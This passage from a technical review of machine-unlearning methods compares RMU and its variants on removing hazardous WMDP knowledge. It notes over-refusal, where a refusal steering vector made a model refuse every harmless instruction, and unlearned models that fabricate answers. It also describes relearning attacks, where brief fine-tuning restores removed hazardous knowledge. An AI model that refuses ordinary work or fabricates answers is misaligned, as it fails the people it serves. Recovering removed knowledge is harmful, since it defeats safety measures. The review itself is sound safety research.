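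*Beyond Forgetting* comes closer to separating them. With random vectors on Zephyr-7B, RMU reached an average WMDP accuracy of 26.5% and an MMLU accuracy of 55.3%, and the additive method reached 25.6% and 55.9%. On Mistral-7B, the WMDP scores were again about a point apart, but RMU kept more general knowledge, with an MMLU accuracy of 57.4% against 53.6%. The two methods used different coefficients, so small gaps are weak evidence that one is better. Replacing the activation did not clearly improve forgetting here, which fits the earlier suggestion that RMU mostly adds a vector and cancels little of the original activation.

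### How random RMU's vector is

Because the coordinates of RMU's $u$ are all positive, two draws are far from orthogonal. Before rescaling, each coordinate has mean 1/2 and mean square 1/3. With $d$ coordinates, the dot product of two independent draws is about $d/4$ and each has squared length about $d/3$, which gives a cosine of

$$\frac{d/4}{d/3} = \frac{3}{4},$$

or an angle of about 41 degrees. Any one draw has a cosine of about 0.87 with the vector whose coordinates are all equal. Runs of RMU with different seeds therefore try variations on one direction, and agreement between them is weak evidence that any direction would do.

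*Beyond Forgetting* proves that the cosine between a vector drawn uniformly from all directions and a fixed vector stays within $\pm\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - 2\exp(-(d-1)\epsilon^2/2)$. For $d = 4096$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, this lower bound is 98.8%, so such a vector is very unlikely to align with a given concept by chance. The guarantee does not cover RMU's $u$, whose cosine with a concept depends mostly on how close that concept is to the all-equal direction.

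### SRMU: a weight for every feature

Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (SRMU), which *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* introduced in December 2025, tries to disturb only the coordinates that matter for hazardous text. Let $v_f$ and $v_r$ be the average activations on batches of forget and retain texts. SRMU computes an importance for each coordinate in one of three ways:

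- The ratio map, $\log\big(1 + v_f/(v_r + \epsilon)\big)$, is large where the forget activation exceeds the retain activation.
- The difference map, $\text{ReLU}(v_f - \lambda v_r)$, is zero unless the forget activation exceeds $\lambda$ times the retain activation.
- The product map multiplies $v_f$ by $v_r$ and divides by the product of their means, so it is large where both are active.

Dividing by the largest entry gives a map $I$ with values up to 1. SRMU then draws a vector $V$ whose coordinates are independently $+1$ or $-1$, and replaces RMU's target with $c_{\text{map}}\,V \odot I$, where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate:

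$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big\|h_\theta(x) - c_{\text{map}}\,V \odot I\big\|^2\Big]$$

The retain loss is RMU's. The ratio formula has no value when $v_f/v_r$ is below $-1$, so the code presumably works with magnitudes.

This target is less selective than its name suggests. A feature with zero importance has a target of zero, so the loss pushes that feature toward zero instead of leaving it unchanged. Using the original activation plus $c_{\text{map}}\,V \odot I$ as the target would avoid this. The product map is even odder because it sets the largest targets on the features that hazardous and ordinary texts share. The paper calls the map dynamic, but its algorithm computes it once before training, so SRMU in that form is RMU with a different fixed target vector.

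The experiments use Zephyr-7B with two kinds of retain set. One is Wikitext, which has little in common with the forget texts. The other is harmless text from the same field as the forget set, which shares 20.8% of its words with that set in biology and 27.5% in cybersecurity.

| Retain set and method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | Average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.7 | 44.8 | 54.7 | 58.5 |
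| Wikitext, RMU | 28.8 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 56.9 |
| Wikitext, Adaptive RMU | 25.3 | 26.7 | 26.0 | 55.0 |
| Wikitext, SRMU | 28.5 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 57.1 |
| Same field, RMU | 48.5 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 51.9 |
| Same field, Adaptive RMU | 49.3 | 37.7 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| Same field, SRMU | 38.3 | 37.1 | 37.7 | 52.5 |

With Wikitext, SRMU's advantage over RMU is about one point of WMDP accuracy and 0.2 points of MMLU accuracy, which is small enough that a new seed could reverse it. Adaptive RMU forgets slightly more but loses two more points of MMLU accuracy.

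With overlapping texts, SRMU removes 57% of the accuracy above chance, against 33% for RMU, at a similar MMLU score. Nearly all the gain over Adaptive RMU is in biology. The paper searched coefficients from 1 to 170 for both older methods, so a badly chosen $c$ is unlikely to explain SRMU's advantage. But SRMU only partly unlearns biology, leaving accuracy at 38.3%, and its MMLU score drops considerably, by six points.

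It is also unclear why a per-feature map should help. The map controls which activation coordinates change, but the trained weights determine which texts trigger the change. The retain loss also penalises movement equally in every coordinate. The ablations might have settled this, but they all use Wikitext.

| Version of SRMU, with Wikitext | WMDP average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27.2 | 57.1 |
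| Target of zero | 53.9 | 58.4 |
| No importance map | 25.0 | 51.7 |
| Coordinates between 0 and 1 in place of $\pm 1$ | 27.6 | 56.7 |
| All coordinates $+1$ | 24.3 | 28.8 |
| All coordinates $-1$ | 25.6 | 24.8 |

Removing the map lowers MMLU accuracy by 5.4 points, which the paper presents as proof that the map is needed. But removing it also lengthens the target, since the map's entries are at most 1, and a longer target is known to lower both scores. A fair test would shorten $V$ to the length of $V \odot I$.

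Random signs seem to matter little, because coordinates drawn between 0 and 1 do almost as well. Yet setting every sign to $+1$ destroys the model's general knowledge, which is hard to explain. Length alone cannot be the cause, because the all-positive target is exactly as long as the full method's target. Before the map is applied, its direction is also only about 30 degrees from a typical vector with coordinates between 0 and 1, which did no such damage. Perhaps the all-positive direction is harmful only beyond some length. Repeated runs at matched lengths would be useful before drawing conclusions.

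### Fixed and redrawn random vectors

The simplest additive target, $h_0(t) + c\,\epsilon$, uses the random steering vector from *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. The vector $\epsilon$ is drawn from a Gaussian and rescaled to unit length, so two draws are nearly orthogonal.

The paper also offers a reason why adding noise should cause forgetting. If $\ell(h)$ is the model's loss on the correct next token given the activation $h$, a second-order expansion gives

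$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h + \xi)\big] \approx \ell(h) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\text{Tr}\big(\nabla^2 \ell(h)\big)$$

for small Gaussian noise $\xi$ with mean zero and variance $\mu$ in each coordinate. The first-order term averages out, and if the loss curves upward the noise raises it. Neither condition describes unlearning very well. Training uses one vector throughout, so the first-order term stays and may have either sign, and the shift is usually several times as long as the activation.

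Keeping the vector fixed is essential. In *Beyond Forgetting*, a fixed vector left WMDP accuracy at 26.5% and MMLU accuracy at 56.4%, while a vector redrawn at every step left WMDP accuracy at 53.1%. On the WMDP data, the cosine between the unlearned model's activations and the original model's was 0.11 with the fixed vector and 0.98 with the redrawn one. If the added vector is at right angles to the original activation, a cosine of 0.11 means the shift is about nine times as long as that activation.

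A line of algebra shows why the redrawn vector fails. For unit vectors $v$ with mean zero,

$$\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\big\|h - (h_0 + c\,v)\big\|^2\Big] = \|h - h_0\|^2 + c^2,$$

which is lowest when the activation does not move at all. Vectors like RMU's should behave differently. Their average has a length of about 0.87, so redrawing $u$ at every step would still leave a target of about $0.87\,c$ along the all-equal direction, and the model would probably forget. CUT is a partial precedent. It picked a novice-minus-expert vector at random for each batch and worked anyway, presumably because those vectors resemble one another.

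Adding a steering vector to the activations instead of replacing them does not make the model much less sensitive to forget-set words in unrelated questions. Changing one wrong answer in an MMLU question to "SARS-CoV-2" produces a reported accuracy drop rate of 20.8 with the random steering vector, 19.0 with RMU and 30.2 with Adaptive RMU.

### Adding or removing a concept

*Beyond Forgetting* studies the effect of adding a vector that represents a concept. For truthfulness, for example, it trains a linear classifier to separate the unlearn-layer activations of true and false answers. The classifier's weights, rescaled to unit length, give the concept vector $\lambda$. Representational addition then uses the target $h_0 + c\,\lambda$. Replacing $\lambda$ with a random vector makes this the same as using the random steering vector.

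The table gives results for Zephyr-7B at layer 7, with $c$ between 14 and 23 for the concept vectors.

| Added vector | WMDP | MMLU | Related behaviour, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 58.4 | |
| Random | 25.6 | 55.9 | |
| Truthfulness | 28.2 | 54.9 | Single-answer accuracy on TruthfulQA, 39.0 → 44.9 |
| Positive sentiment | 26.5 | 54.8 | Negative reviews labelled positive, 13.3 → 44.9 |
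| Refusal | 26.7 | 51.7 | Harmless requests refused, 8.6 → 37.5 |
| Naming capitals | 27.4 | 54.8 | Correct capitals without an instruction, 24.6 → 69.0 |
| Japanese | 25.1 | 55.1 | Continuations containing Japanese, 0 → 50 |

The choice of vector barely affects forgetting but strongly affects the resulting behaviour, and random vectors generally do not produce the same gains as concept vectors. On the capitals task, a random vector lowered accuracy to 11.2%. RMU can also use a concept vector as its replacement target, but the effect is weaker than with an additive shift. With the truthfulness vector as the target, TruthfulQA accuracy reached only 39.5%, perhaps because an additive shift preserves more information about the question for later layers to use.

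Representational ablation is meant to do the reverse and remove the concept from the activation. Its target is

$$h_0 - c\,\langle h_0, \lambda\rangle\,\lambda,$$

where $\langle h_0, \lambda\rangle$ is the length of the activation's component along $\lambda$. With $c = 1$ this removes the component exactly. Most of the Zephyr-7B runs used values between 40 and 120, which does something else. At $c = 50$, the target contains the component multiplied by $-49$. Ablation at that strength is a large push away from the concept, with a length proportional to how much of the concept the activation contained.

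Ablation with a random vector may cause little forgetting because the push it gives activations is too short. *Beyond Forgetting* instead attributes the result to random vectors being unrelated to any concept. At $c = 50$, an activation of norm 3 with a cosine of 0.1 to a concept vector gets a push of length 15. A random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with the activation, so the push is only 2.3. The published scores fit this explanation closely if each random run used the same coefficient as the concept it accompanied. On that assumption, WMDP accuracy after random ablation falls steadily as the coefficient rises: 52.1% at 40, 50.2% at 50, 47.9% at 68, 43.8% at 90 and 37.7% at 120. Random directions therefore seem to work for ablation too, if the push is long enough.

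### Additive targets at deeper layers

An additive target should suit deep layers better than a fixed replacement target because the trained layers do not have to cancel anything. *Beyond Forgetting* tested this on Zephyr-7B at layers 15 and 30, searching for a suitable coefficient at each layer. Cells give WMDP accuracy, then MMLU accuracy.

| Layer | Add random | Add truthfulness | Ablate random | Ablate truthfulness |
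|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25.6 / 55.9 | 28.2 / 54.9 | 50.2 / 57.7 | 32.9 / 52.0 |
| 15 | 29.9 / 55.5 | 30.1 / 55.6 | 49.1 / 54.2 | 32.3 / 40.1 |
| 30 | 47.9 / 58.7 | 32.0 / 57.2 | 25.7 / 30.9 | 36.3 / 46.8 |

At layer 15, addition works well with either vector, with scores close to Adaptive RMU's. Additive targets still need a longer vector in deeper layers. The chosen coefficient rose from 14 at layer 7 to 35 at layer 15 and 2,600 at layer 30. Ablating truthfulness at layer 15 lowered MMLU accuracy by 18 points, which the paper suggests may be because concepts are more entangled in deep layers.

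The choice of vector clearly changes how much the model forgets only at layer 30. The truthfulness vector lowered WMDP accuracy to 32.0% with little loss of general knowledge, while a random vector left it at 47.9%. Truthfulness itself seems unrelated to this difference, since TruthfulQA accuracy at that layer was 38.4%, slightly below the original model's.

The scoring method may explain the gap. Only one layer follows layer 30, so a shift there reaches the output scores almost directly and changes each letter's score by nearly the same amount on every question. If the changes are similar across A, B, C and D, the right letter often keeps the highest score. A vector that happens to favour one letter pushes accuracy toward 25% even when the model's knowledge is intact. Counting how often the model picks each letter would test this explanation, as would trying a dozen random vectors.

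### ReVa: a refusal target after RMU

When asked about unlearned material, RMU models tend to produce made-up answers or gibberish, when ideally they would decline to answer. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zephyr-7B with RMU declined to answer only 1.4% of about 1,200 biology questions, slightly less often than the original model.

Their remedy, ReVa, trains a model a second time after RMU. They ask it 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith, and instruct it to admit uncertainty. At each layer, they average the activations just before the answer begins to get a vector $r$. They then train the model for up to 150 steps using RMU's loss, with $0.8\,r$ as the target at layer 18.

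| Method on Zephyr-7B | Refuses (%) | Refuses and holds to it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| RMU, then fine-tuning on refusals | 63.4 | 26.2 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 |

The last column counts refusals that the model maintains after the follow-up question "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" ReVa's advantage is that its refusals are more stable under this question, although its refusal rate fell from 64% to 25% over five rounds of rephrased questions. WMDP-Bio accuracy was 30.6% and MMLU accuracy was 57.6%. Of the four layers tested, layers 15 and 18 gave similar refusal rates, and layer 24 gave only 43.3%. The method does not carry over to multiple-choice tests, where the model rarely picks an added "I don't know" option.

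ReVa needs to be applied after RMU. Applied directly to the original model, it left WMDP-Bio accuracy between 64.4% and 64.7%. Gu and colleagues describe this result as superficial refusal, but they report that the model refused at most 2.7% of the questions.

The target's length and depth may explain this. The vector $r$ is an average of ordinary activations. If the code does not rescale it, the target is no longer than a typical activation, and the trained layers would have to cancel most of the original activation to reach it. After RMU, the activations of hazardous prompts at layer 18 already contain the same large random vector, so they are easy to recognise and one correction works for all of them. *Beyond Forgetting* did produce forgetting with a refusal vector without running RMU first, but it added the vector at layer 7 with a coefficient of 18.

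### What the direction contributes

The evidence suggests that a target vector's length matters more than its direction for lowering WMDP accuracy at early and middle layers. SRMU with a target of zero produced almost no forgetting, while long vectors for truthfulness, Japanese and random noise all brought accuracy near chance. The direction still has to stay fixed during training, and a few directions may be harmful, as the all-positive vector was.

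Length is not sufficient, however, because it takes training to make the shift depend on the text. *Beyond Forgetting* also added concept vectors to every prompt at inference time, without changing any weights. TruthfulQA accuracy rose with the coefficient, but WMDP and MMLU accuracy either stayed level or fell together.

It does so imperfectly, as concept vectors show. Adding the refusal vector to Llama-3-8B raised the share of harmless instructions it refused from 3.8% to 100%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%. A retain loss computed on Wikitext evidently does not protect chat instructions, and MMLU does not detect the damage. With a random vector the refusal rate was 4.8%, but the shift may well have reached those instructions too without producing the refusal phrases that the search looked for.

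This favors random directions as the default, since they are unlikely to give the model a new behavior. The argument for a concept vector is that it makes the output more readable. A language model acting as judge often rated the resulting text better on WMDP questions, though it rated the text worse on MMLU questions.

A random direction can also harm the model. After one run with a random vector, Mistral-7B failed to give a valid label for 93.2% of positive film reviews, although it still scored 51.3% on MMLU. Another run, scored on negative reviews, had an invalid rate of 0.5%. It is safer to try several random vectors and test each on prompts that resemble neither the forget set nor the retain set.

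## Sensitivity to coefficients, retain data and model

RMU and Adaptive RMU work only within a fairly narrow range of settings, which depends on the model, the retain set and the knowledge to be removed. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) found that most combinations of settings either left the model unaffected or significantly harmed its general ability. Its search on Llama-3-8B covered retain weights $\alpha$ from 1 to 10,000 in powers of ten and training runs of 100 to 300 batches. The selected settings were $\alpha = 1000$ and 250 batches.

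*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) keeps the unlearn layer at 7 and trains the usual three layers, but it gives the retain loss much less weight. The standard weight is 1,200 times that of the forget loss, while this paper uses 8 times for MMLU knowledge and 4 times for a dataset called Years. Its steering coefficients $c$, 10 and 15, are much closer to the usual 6.5. The retain weight may therefore need more care than $c$, yet most comparisons of RMU variants leave it fixed.

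### Retain text from the same field

The standard setup uses Wikitext as the retain set to protect general knowledge, though its text is very different from a virology paper. Dang and colleagues also trained Adaptive RMU on Zephyr-7B using Li and colleagues' retain sets of biology papers and GitHub passages. They kept all other settings the same, including $\beta = 5$ and $\alpha = 1200$.

| Unlearn layer | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
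|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| 5 | 62.9 | 40.1 | 57.9 |
| 6 | 28.1 | 24.6 | 30.1 |
| 7 | 62.6 | 33.3 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 49.9 | 33.9 | 38.3 |
| 9 | 64.2 | 40.8 | 57.6 |
| 10 | 29.6 | 25.1 | 29.3 |
| 11 | 62.0 | 41.3 | 57.1 |
| 18 | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |

Biology accuracy falls substantially only at layers 6, 8 and 10. At the other 26 layers it stays within two points of its original value. Unlearning at layers 6 and 10 brings accuracy on hazardous questions close to chance, but it also removes about 85% of the model's above-chance accuracy on MMLU. The only sign of selective forgetting is at layer 7, where cybersecurity accuracy drops by ten points and MMLU accuracy by half a point.

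Dang and colleagues attribute this to the forget and retain sets sharing too much text. They sampled 1,000 documents from each set and measured what percentage of the words in a retain text also occur in forget texts. The overlap was 20.8% for biology and 27.5% for cybersecurity. For two-word sequences, it was 5.5% and 12.3%.

These figures are hard to interpret without the same measurement for Wikitext. Any two English texts share words such as "the" and pairs such as "of the", so 20.8% could be high or ordinary. Cybersecurity also has the larger overlap, yet it was the only subject that unlearning at layer 7 partly removed.

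*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes a related problem in the biology and cybersecurity forget sets, which consist mostly of benign text. A paper on a dangerous virus, for example, also has ordinary sentences about cell culture and statistics. The forget loss pushes the activations of those sentences toward the target, while the retain loss keeps the activations of similar sentences close to their original values.

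With $\alpha = 1200$, the retain loss dominates, much as it does for start tokens. An activation that occurs in both kinds of text would move less than 0.1% of the way to the target. At $\alpha = 10$ it would move 9%, but it would move just as far in harmless text. Lowering $\alpha$ can help only where the trained layers already represent the two kinds of text somewhat differently.

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* concludes from its sweeps that better tuning would not make RMU or Adaptive RMU work on overlapping data. But the sweeps varied only the size of the target and kept the retain weight $\alpha$ at 1,200, so the conclusion doesn't cover other values of $\alpha$.

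Overlap does not explain the collapse of MMLU accuracy very well either. MMLU includes law, history and philosophy, which have little in common with biology papers or code. The retain loss covers text on many such subjects when the retain set is Wikitext, but not when it is same-field text, so training on the latter can disturb them without raising that loss. The failures at layers 6 and 10 may therefore come from a retain set that is too narrow.

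A mixed retain set would address both problems. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) arrived at one by trial and error on Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, after finding the original corpora and Wikitext difficult to use, especially for biology and for methods other than RMU. A language model then wrote questions and answers based on the corpora. The final retain set was half question-answer pairs from the harmless corpora and half Wikitext.

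Selective forgetting can still occur with same-field retain text when the loss is different. *Forget What Comes Next* uses such text in its WMDP experiments, where its independence loss lowered Llama-3-70B's cybersecurity accuracy from 53.0% to 27.6%. MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, averaged over three seeds. The paper did not test RMU on that model, so the model's size may explain the result as much as the loss does.

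That paper's choice of retain text follows OpenUnlearning, a shared framework for testing unlearning methods. WMDP scores obtained with this text are not comparable with the many published scores that rely on Wikitext, even when the model and method have the same names.

### Neighbouring subjects and facts

With Wikitext as the retain set, Adaptive RMU had the opposite problem, forgetting too much, when it removed school economics, law and physics. At 11 of the 29 layers, accuracy on both economics and law fell below 40%, but accuracy on the remaining subjects also fell by 11 to 29 points.

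The losses are too large to be explained by harm to closely related subjects, such as econometrics or jurisprudence, though some harm there would be understandable. If six of the 51 remaining subjects fell to chance and the rest stayed the same, the average would drop by only about 4 points, but at layer 7 it dropped by 19.5. The model may have learned to disrupt any text that reads like study material, since using Wikipedia articles as retain data does little to preserve performance on text in that style.

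The layer 19 result shows that unlearning can be more selective for at least one subject. Physics accuracy fell from 38.5% to 26.9%, while accuracy on the retained subjects fell by only 1.2 points. However, economics and law stayed above 54%. Dang and colleagues give one retained-subject score for each layer, which suggests that a single model had to forget all three subjects. If so, their results cannot show which subject's removal lowered that score.

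*Forget What Comes Next* provides a better-controlled test. It fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on invented facts about 1,024 people, each with one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors. Every combination of occupation and major applied to 16 people, so neither fact could be used to predict the other. The task was to forget the occupations of 256 people and keep their majors. The retain set contained questions about majors, and half of the people in it were among those 256.

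RMU brought occupation accuracy close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, but it also lowered accuracy on majors from 99% to 19%. The independence loss kept accuracy on majors at 97%. These are averages over three seeds. The gap remained after tuning RMU's layer and other settings, so bad settings are unlikely to explain it.

The paper attributes the failure to RMU collapsing activations to a single point. This does not fully explain why the majors were lost, since the retain loss is meant to preserve their activations. The trained layers must also have failed to separate two questions that name the same person and differ only in the fact requested.

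*Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* reports that RMU remained effective with the competition's own retain documents, but the entry's 7B model lost most of the biographies it was supposed to keep.

### A loss without a steering coefficient

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* tries to remove two of the settings that need tuning. For hazardous knowledge, it replaces squared distance with cosine distance:

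$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{t \in x}\Big(1 - \frac{h_\theta(t)\cdot c\,u}{\|h_\theta(t)\|\,\|c\,u\|}\Big)\Big]$$

The coefficient $c$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and only the angle between the activation and $u$ matters. The retain loss changes in the same way and compares the direction of each activation with its original direction. For a unit vector $\hat h = h/\|h\|$,

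$$1 - \hat h \cdot u = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat h - u\|^2,$$

so this is RMU's loss applied to activations after rescaling them to length 1, apart from a factor of two.

The cosine loss should suit deep layers better than RMU with a small $c$. At norm 30, adding more than $6.5\,u$ does not lower the RMU loss further when $c = 6.5$. The cosine loss keeps falling as the trained layers add more of $u$, so it still favors larger additions at $65\,u$ and beyond. Each token also contributes at most 2 to the loss, so a start token with a huge norm cannot dominate it.

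The retain loss has a weakness, though, because it ignores changes in norm. If training doubled the norm of every ordinary activation at the unlearn layer, the retain loss would still be zero. The next layer would receive the same normalised input and add the same vector, but that vector would change the direction of the residual stream only about half as much. The paper describes changes in norm as harmless, which is true for the next layer's input but not for the layers after it. RMU's original retain loss penalises such changes.

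### Learning the retain weight

The paper also treats $\alpha$ as a parameter to learn during training, because the best value varied substantially across models and datasets. It uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that tries values and makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward is higher when $\alpha$ gives a lower total loss, $L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$.

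This objective has a trivial solution. If the model's weights stay the same,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = L_{\text{retain}} \geq 0,$$

so reducing $\alpha$ lowers the total loss whenever ordinary activations have changed at all. With a forget loss of 0.5 and a retain loss of 0.01, for example, the total is 0.93 at $\alpha = 43$ and 0.504 at $\alpha = 0.41$. The model is identical in both cases. Taken to its limit, the rule would turn off the retain loss.

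A higher $\alpha$ could still earn a reward if it led to weight updates that reduced the loss later. Over a single step, the learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ limits that benefit but not the direct penalty. The reward as described therefore favours forgetting over retention.

The final values of $\alpha$ were 43 for Llama-3.1-8B, 78 for Mistral-7B, 5.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.41 for Olmo3-7B. The paper lists them with its toxicity experiments, so they may not apply to hazardous knowledge. None of them is zero, but without the starting values readers cannot tell whether training reached a balance or ended while $\alpha$ was still falling. If 0.41 did apply to the cosine losses, completely reversing the direction of an ordinary activation would add only 0.82 to the total loss, less than the 1 added by a forget token at right angles to $u$.

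A safer rule would set $\alpha$ using a measure whose formula does not include $\alpha$, such as accuracy on held-out questions. Another option is to cap the retain loss and raise $\alpha$ whenever the loss exceeds the cap, which moves $\alpha$ in the opposite direction from the paper's rule.

### Four models and a combined score

The paper compares RMU, Adaptive RMU and its own method on four models using S-unlearning, the combined score it also uses for toxicity. For WMDP accuracy $w$ and MMLU accuracy $m$, both corrected for guessing, the score is

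$$S = \Big(1 - \frac{w - 0.25}{0.75}\Big)\cdot\frac{m - 0.25}{0.75},$$

with each fraction limited to the range from 0 to 1. The paper writes out only the second factor in full, but this reading of the first fits its scores for the original models.

| Model | Before | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Cosine loss, learned $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
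| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Both zeros must come from the MMLU factor, because the forgetting factor is zero only if the model answers every WMDP question correctly, which is not plausible. A score that rounds to 0.00 therefore means MMLU accuracy was at or very near 25%. Adaptive RMU destroyed the measurable general knowledge of Mistral-7B, and the paper's own method did the same to Llama-3.1-8B.

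The other scores need careful interpretation because a model that has forgotten nothing, with 55% on WMDP and 60% on MMLU, already scores 0.28. A model that has forgotten everything but lost 14 points of MMLU accuracy gets the same score. An unchanged score can therefore mean that unlearning had no effect or that the loss in MMLU accuracy offset the forgetting. The first explanation is more likely for Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo3-7B, since the paper describes all methods as struggling on these models.

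Adaptive RMU scored the same as RMU on Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo3-7B. It should have helped if RMU had failed only because its target was too short. The cosine loss, which has no target length, gained only 0.03 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.08 on Olmo3-7B. Something other than $c$ probably limits forgetting on these models, perhaps too large a retain weight.

### Two results for Mistral-7B

Adaptive RMU's score of zero on Mistral-7B is surprising because Dang and colleagues obtained good results with the same method and a model of the same name. At layer 7, accuracy was 26.3% on both biology and cybersecurity and 55.7% on MMLU. With the two WMDP accuracies averaged, these results give an S-unlearning score of 0.40, equal to RMU's in the table above. None of the 29 layers they tested gives a score of zero, and even layer 11, where MMLU accuracy fell to 35.1%, would score 0.13.

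The two experiments differ in several respects, and the later paper does not report some of the settings that matter most.

| Setting | Dang and colleagues | *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling factor $\beta$ | 5 | Not reported |
| Unlearn layer | Every layer from 3 to 31 | Not reported |
| Retain weight $\alpha$ | 1,200 | Fixed, value not reported |
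| Training length | 500 steps of 4 texts | Two epochs |
| Optimiser | AdamW | Adam |
| Loss over a text's tokens | Distance of the average activation | Sum over tokens |

The layer alone probably does not explain the zero, since no layer caused so much damage under Dang and colleagues' settings. A larger $\beta$, a smaller $\alpha$ or longer training could each explain it. Dang and colleagues' 500 steps cover 2,000 texts, and two epochs may involve many more. Summing the loss over tokens instead of averaging it could also weaken the retain loss, even with the same $\alpha$. If forget texts were 512 tokens long and retain texts averaged 128, each retain text would count for a quarter as much, relative to a forget text, as it would under averaging.

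This pattern might also come from using one configuration on every model. In Dang and colleagues' results, a $\beta$ of 5 seemed rather weak for Llama-3-8B and rather strong for Mistral-7B. In the four-model comparison, Adaptive RMU was likewise too weak on Llama and too strong on Mistral. Dang and colleagues' layer 7 result on Llama-3-8B corresponds to a score of 0.45, well above the 0.32 for Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Adaptive RMU can fail badly without careful tuning, but weak evidence about how it performs when tuned for the model.

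The same reservation applies to the cosine method's zero on Llama-3.1-8B, and it is a bigger problem for that method because learning $\alpha$ was supposed to remove the need for extensive manual tuning.

### Re-tests and random seeds

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* re-tested Adaptive RMU in the standard Wikitext setting and came close to Dang and colleagues' original result. Adaptive RMU again forgot slightly more than RMU and lost about two more points of MMLU accuracy. Both experiments used Zephyr-7B, so their agreement doesn't show whether the result holds for other models.

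*Forget What Comes Next* tested RMU harder, and on other kinds of knowledge. It ran about 2,400 settings across seven methods and compared the best balance each could reach between forgetting and general ability. This comparison is much fairer than using one run per method, because the choice of run can change the ranking. On a benchmark of news articles, it measured how much general ability Llama-2-7B kept once it reproduced the articles no better than a model trained without them. Even after a search over $c$, $\alpha$ and the learning rate, RMU kept 68%, compared with 83% for gradient ascent and 91% for the independence loss.

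The largest models in these comparisons of Adaptive RMU have about eight billion parameters. Dang and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test much larger ones. Li and colleagues showed that plain RMU works on Yi-34B and Mixtral, but only after choosing new coefficients for each.

Few of these experiments measure how much results vary between random seeds. RMU's seed determines the random direction and may also determine the order of the texts. *Beyond Forgetting* reports two results for adding a random vector to Mistral-7B's activations. WMDP accuracy is 25.5% in both, but MMLU accuracy is 53.6% in one and 55.9% in the other. This 2.3-point difference could come from the seed or the settings, and it is larger than the 1.8-point gap in MMLU accuracy between RMU and Adaptive RMU at layer 7.

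Repeating the unlearning run is only part of the solution. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025), whose experiments use image models, argues for varying the seed of the original training as well. With $I$ original models and $J$ unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2}{IJ}.$$

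More runs on one model reduce only the second term. Researchers are unlikely to retrain a 7B model from scratch five times for an unlearning study, so testing several existing models is the practical substitute. Ten seeds on Zephyr-7B would give a reliable result for that model, but the four-model comparison shows that it might be a poor guide to results on Llama or Mistral.

Repeating an unlearning run with different seeds takes little compute. In *Forget What Comes Next*, an RMU run on Zephyr-7B took about 12 minutes on two A100 processors, and testing the model took another 11. At that rate, five seeds at each of 29 layers would take about 56 hours, or somewhat longer because deeper layers require more computation. That would be enough to tell whether the jumps between neighbouring layers in Dang and colleagues' tables come from the layers themselves or from variation between runs.

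## Adding losses that resist relearning

A short run of ordinary fine-tuning can undo RMU. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an RMU-unlearned Zephyr-7B for one epoch on 20 samples from the forget set. Its WMDP-Bio accuracy rose from 34% to 61%, close to the original model's 64%. Twenty samples can hardly contain the answers to the benchmark's 1,273 questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

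Several methods keep RMU's loss and add a term or constraint to make this recovery harder. Most of them simulate an attack during training by disturbing the model and training it to stay misdirected anyway. None of the papers below applied its method to Adaptive RMU. Random noise augmentation also adds to RMU's training, but it mainly protects ordinary prompts that contain forget-set words.

### Disturbing the activations

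Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, disturb the activations on forget texts. For each text $x$, an adversary looks for a short vector $\delta$ that makes the model good at predicting the text again:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; -\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t};\, \delta)$$

The forget loss then becomes $\|h_\theta(t;\delta^*) - c\,u\|^2$, while the retain loss stays as in RMU. A training step has four parts.

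1. The adversary takes several gradient steps on $\delta$, shortening it to length $\epsilon$ whenever it grows too long.
2. With $\delta$ fixed, the forget texts pass through the disturbed model and give the forget loss.
3. Retain texts pass through the undisturbed model and give the retain loss.
4. The optimiser updates the weights.

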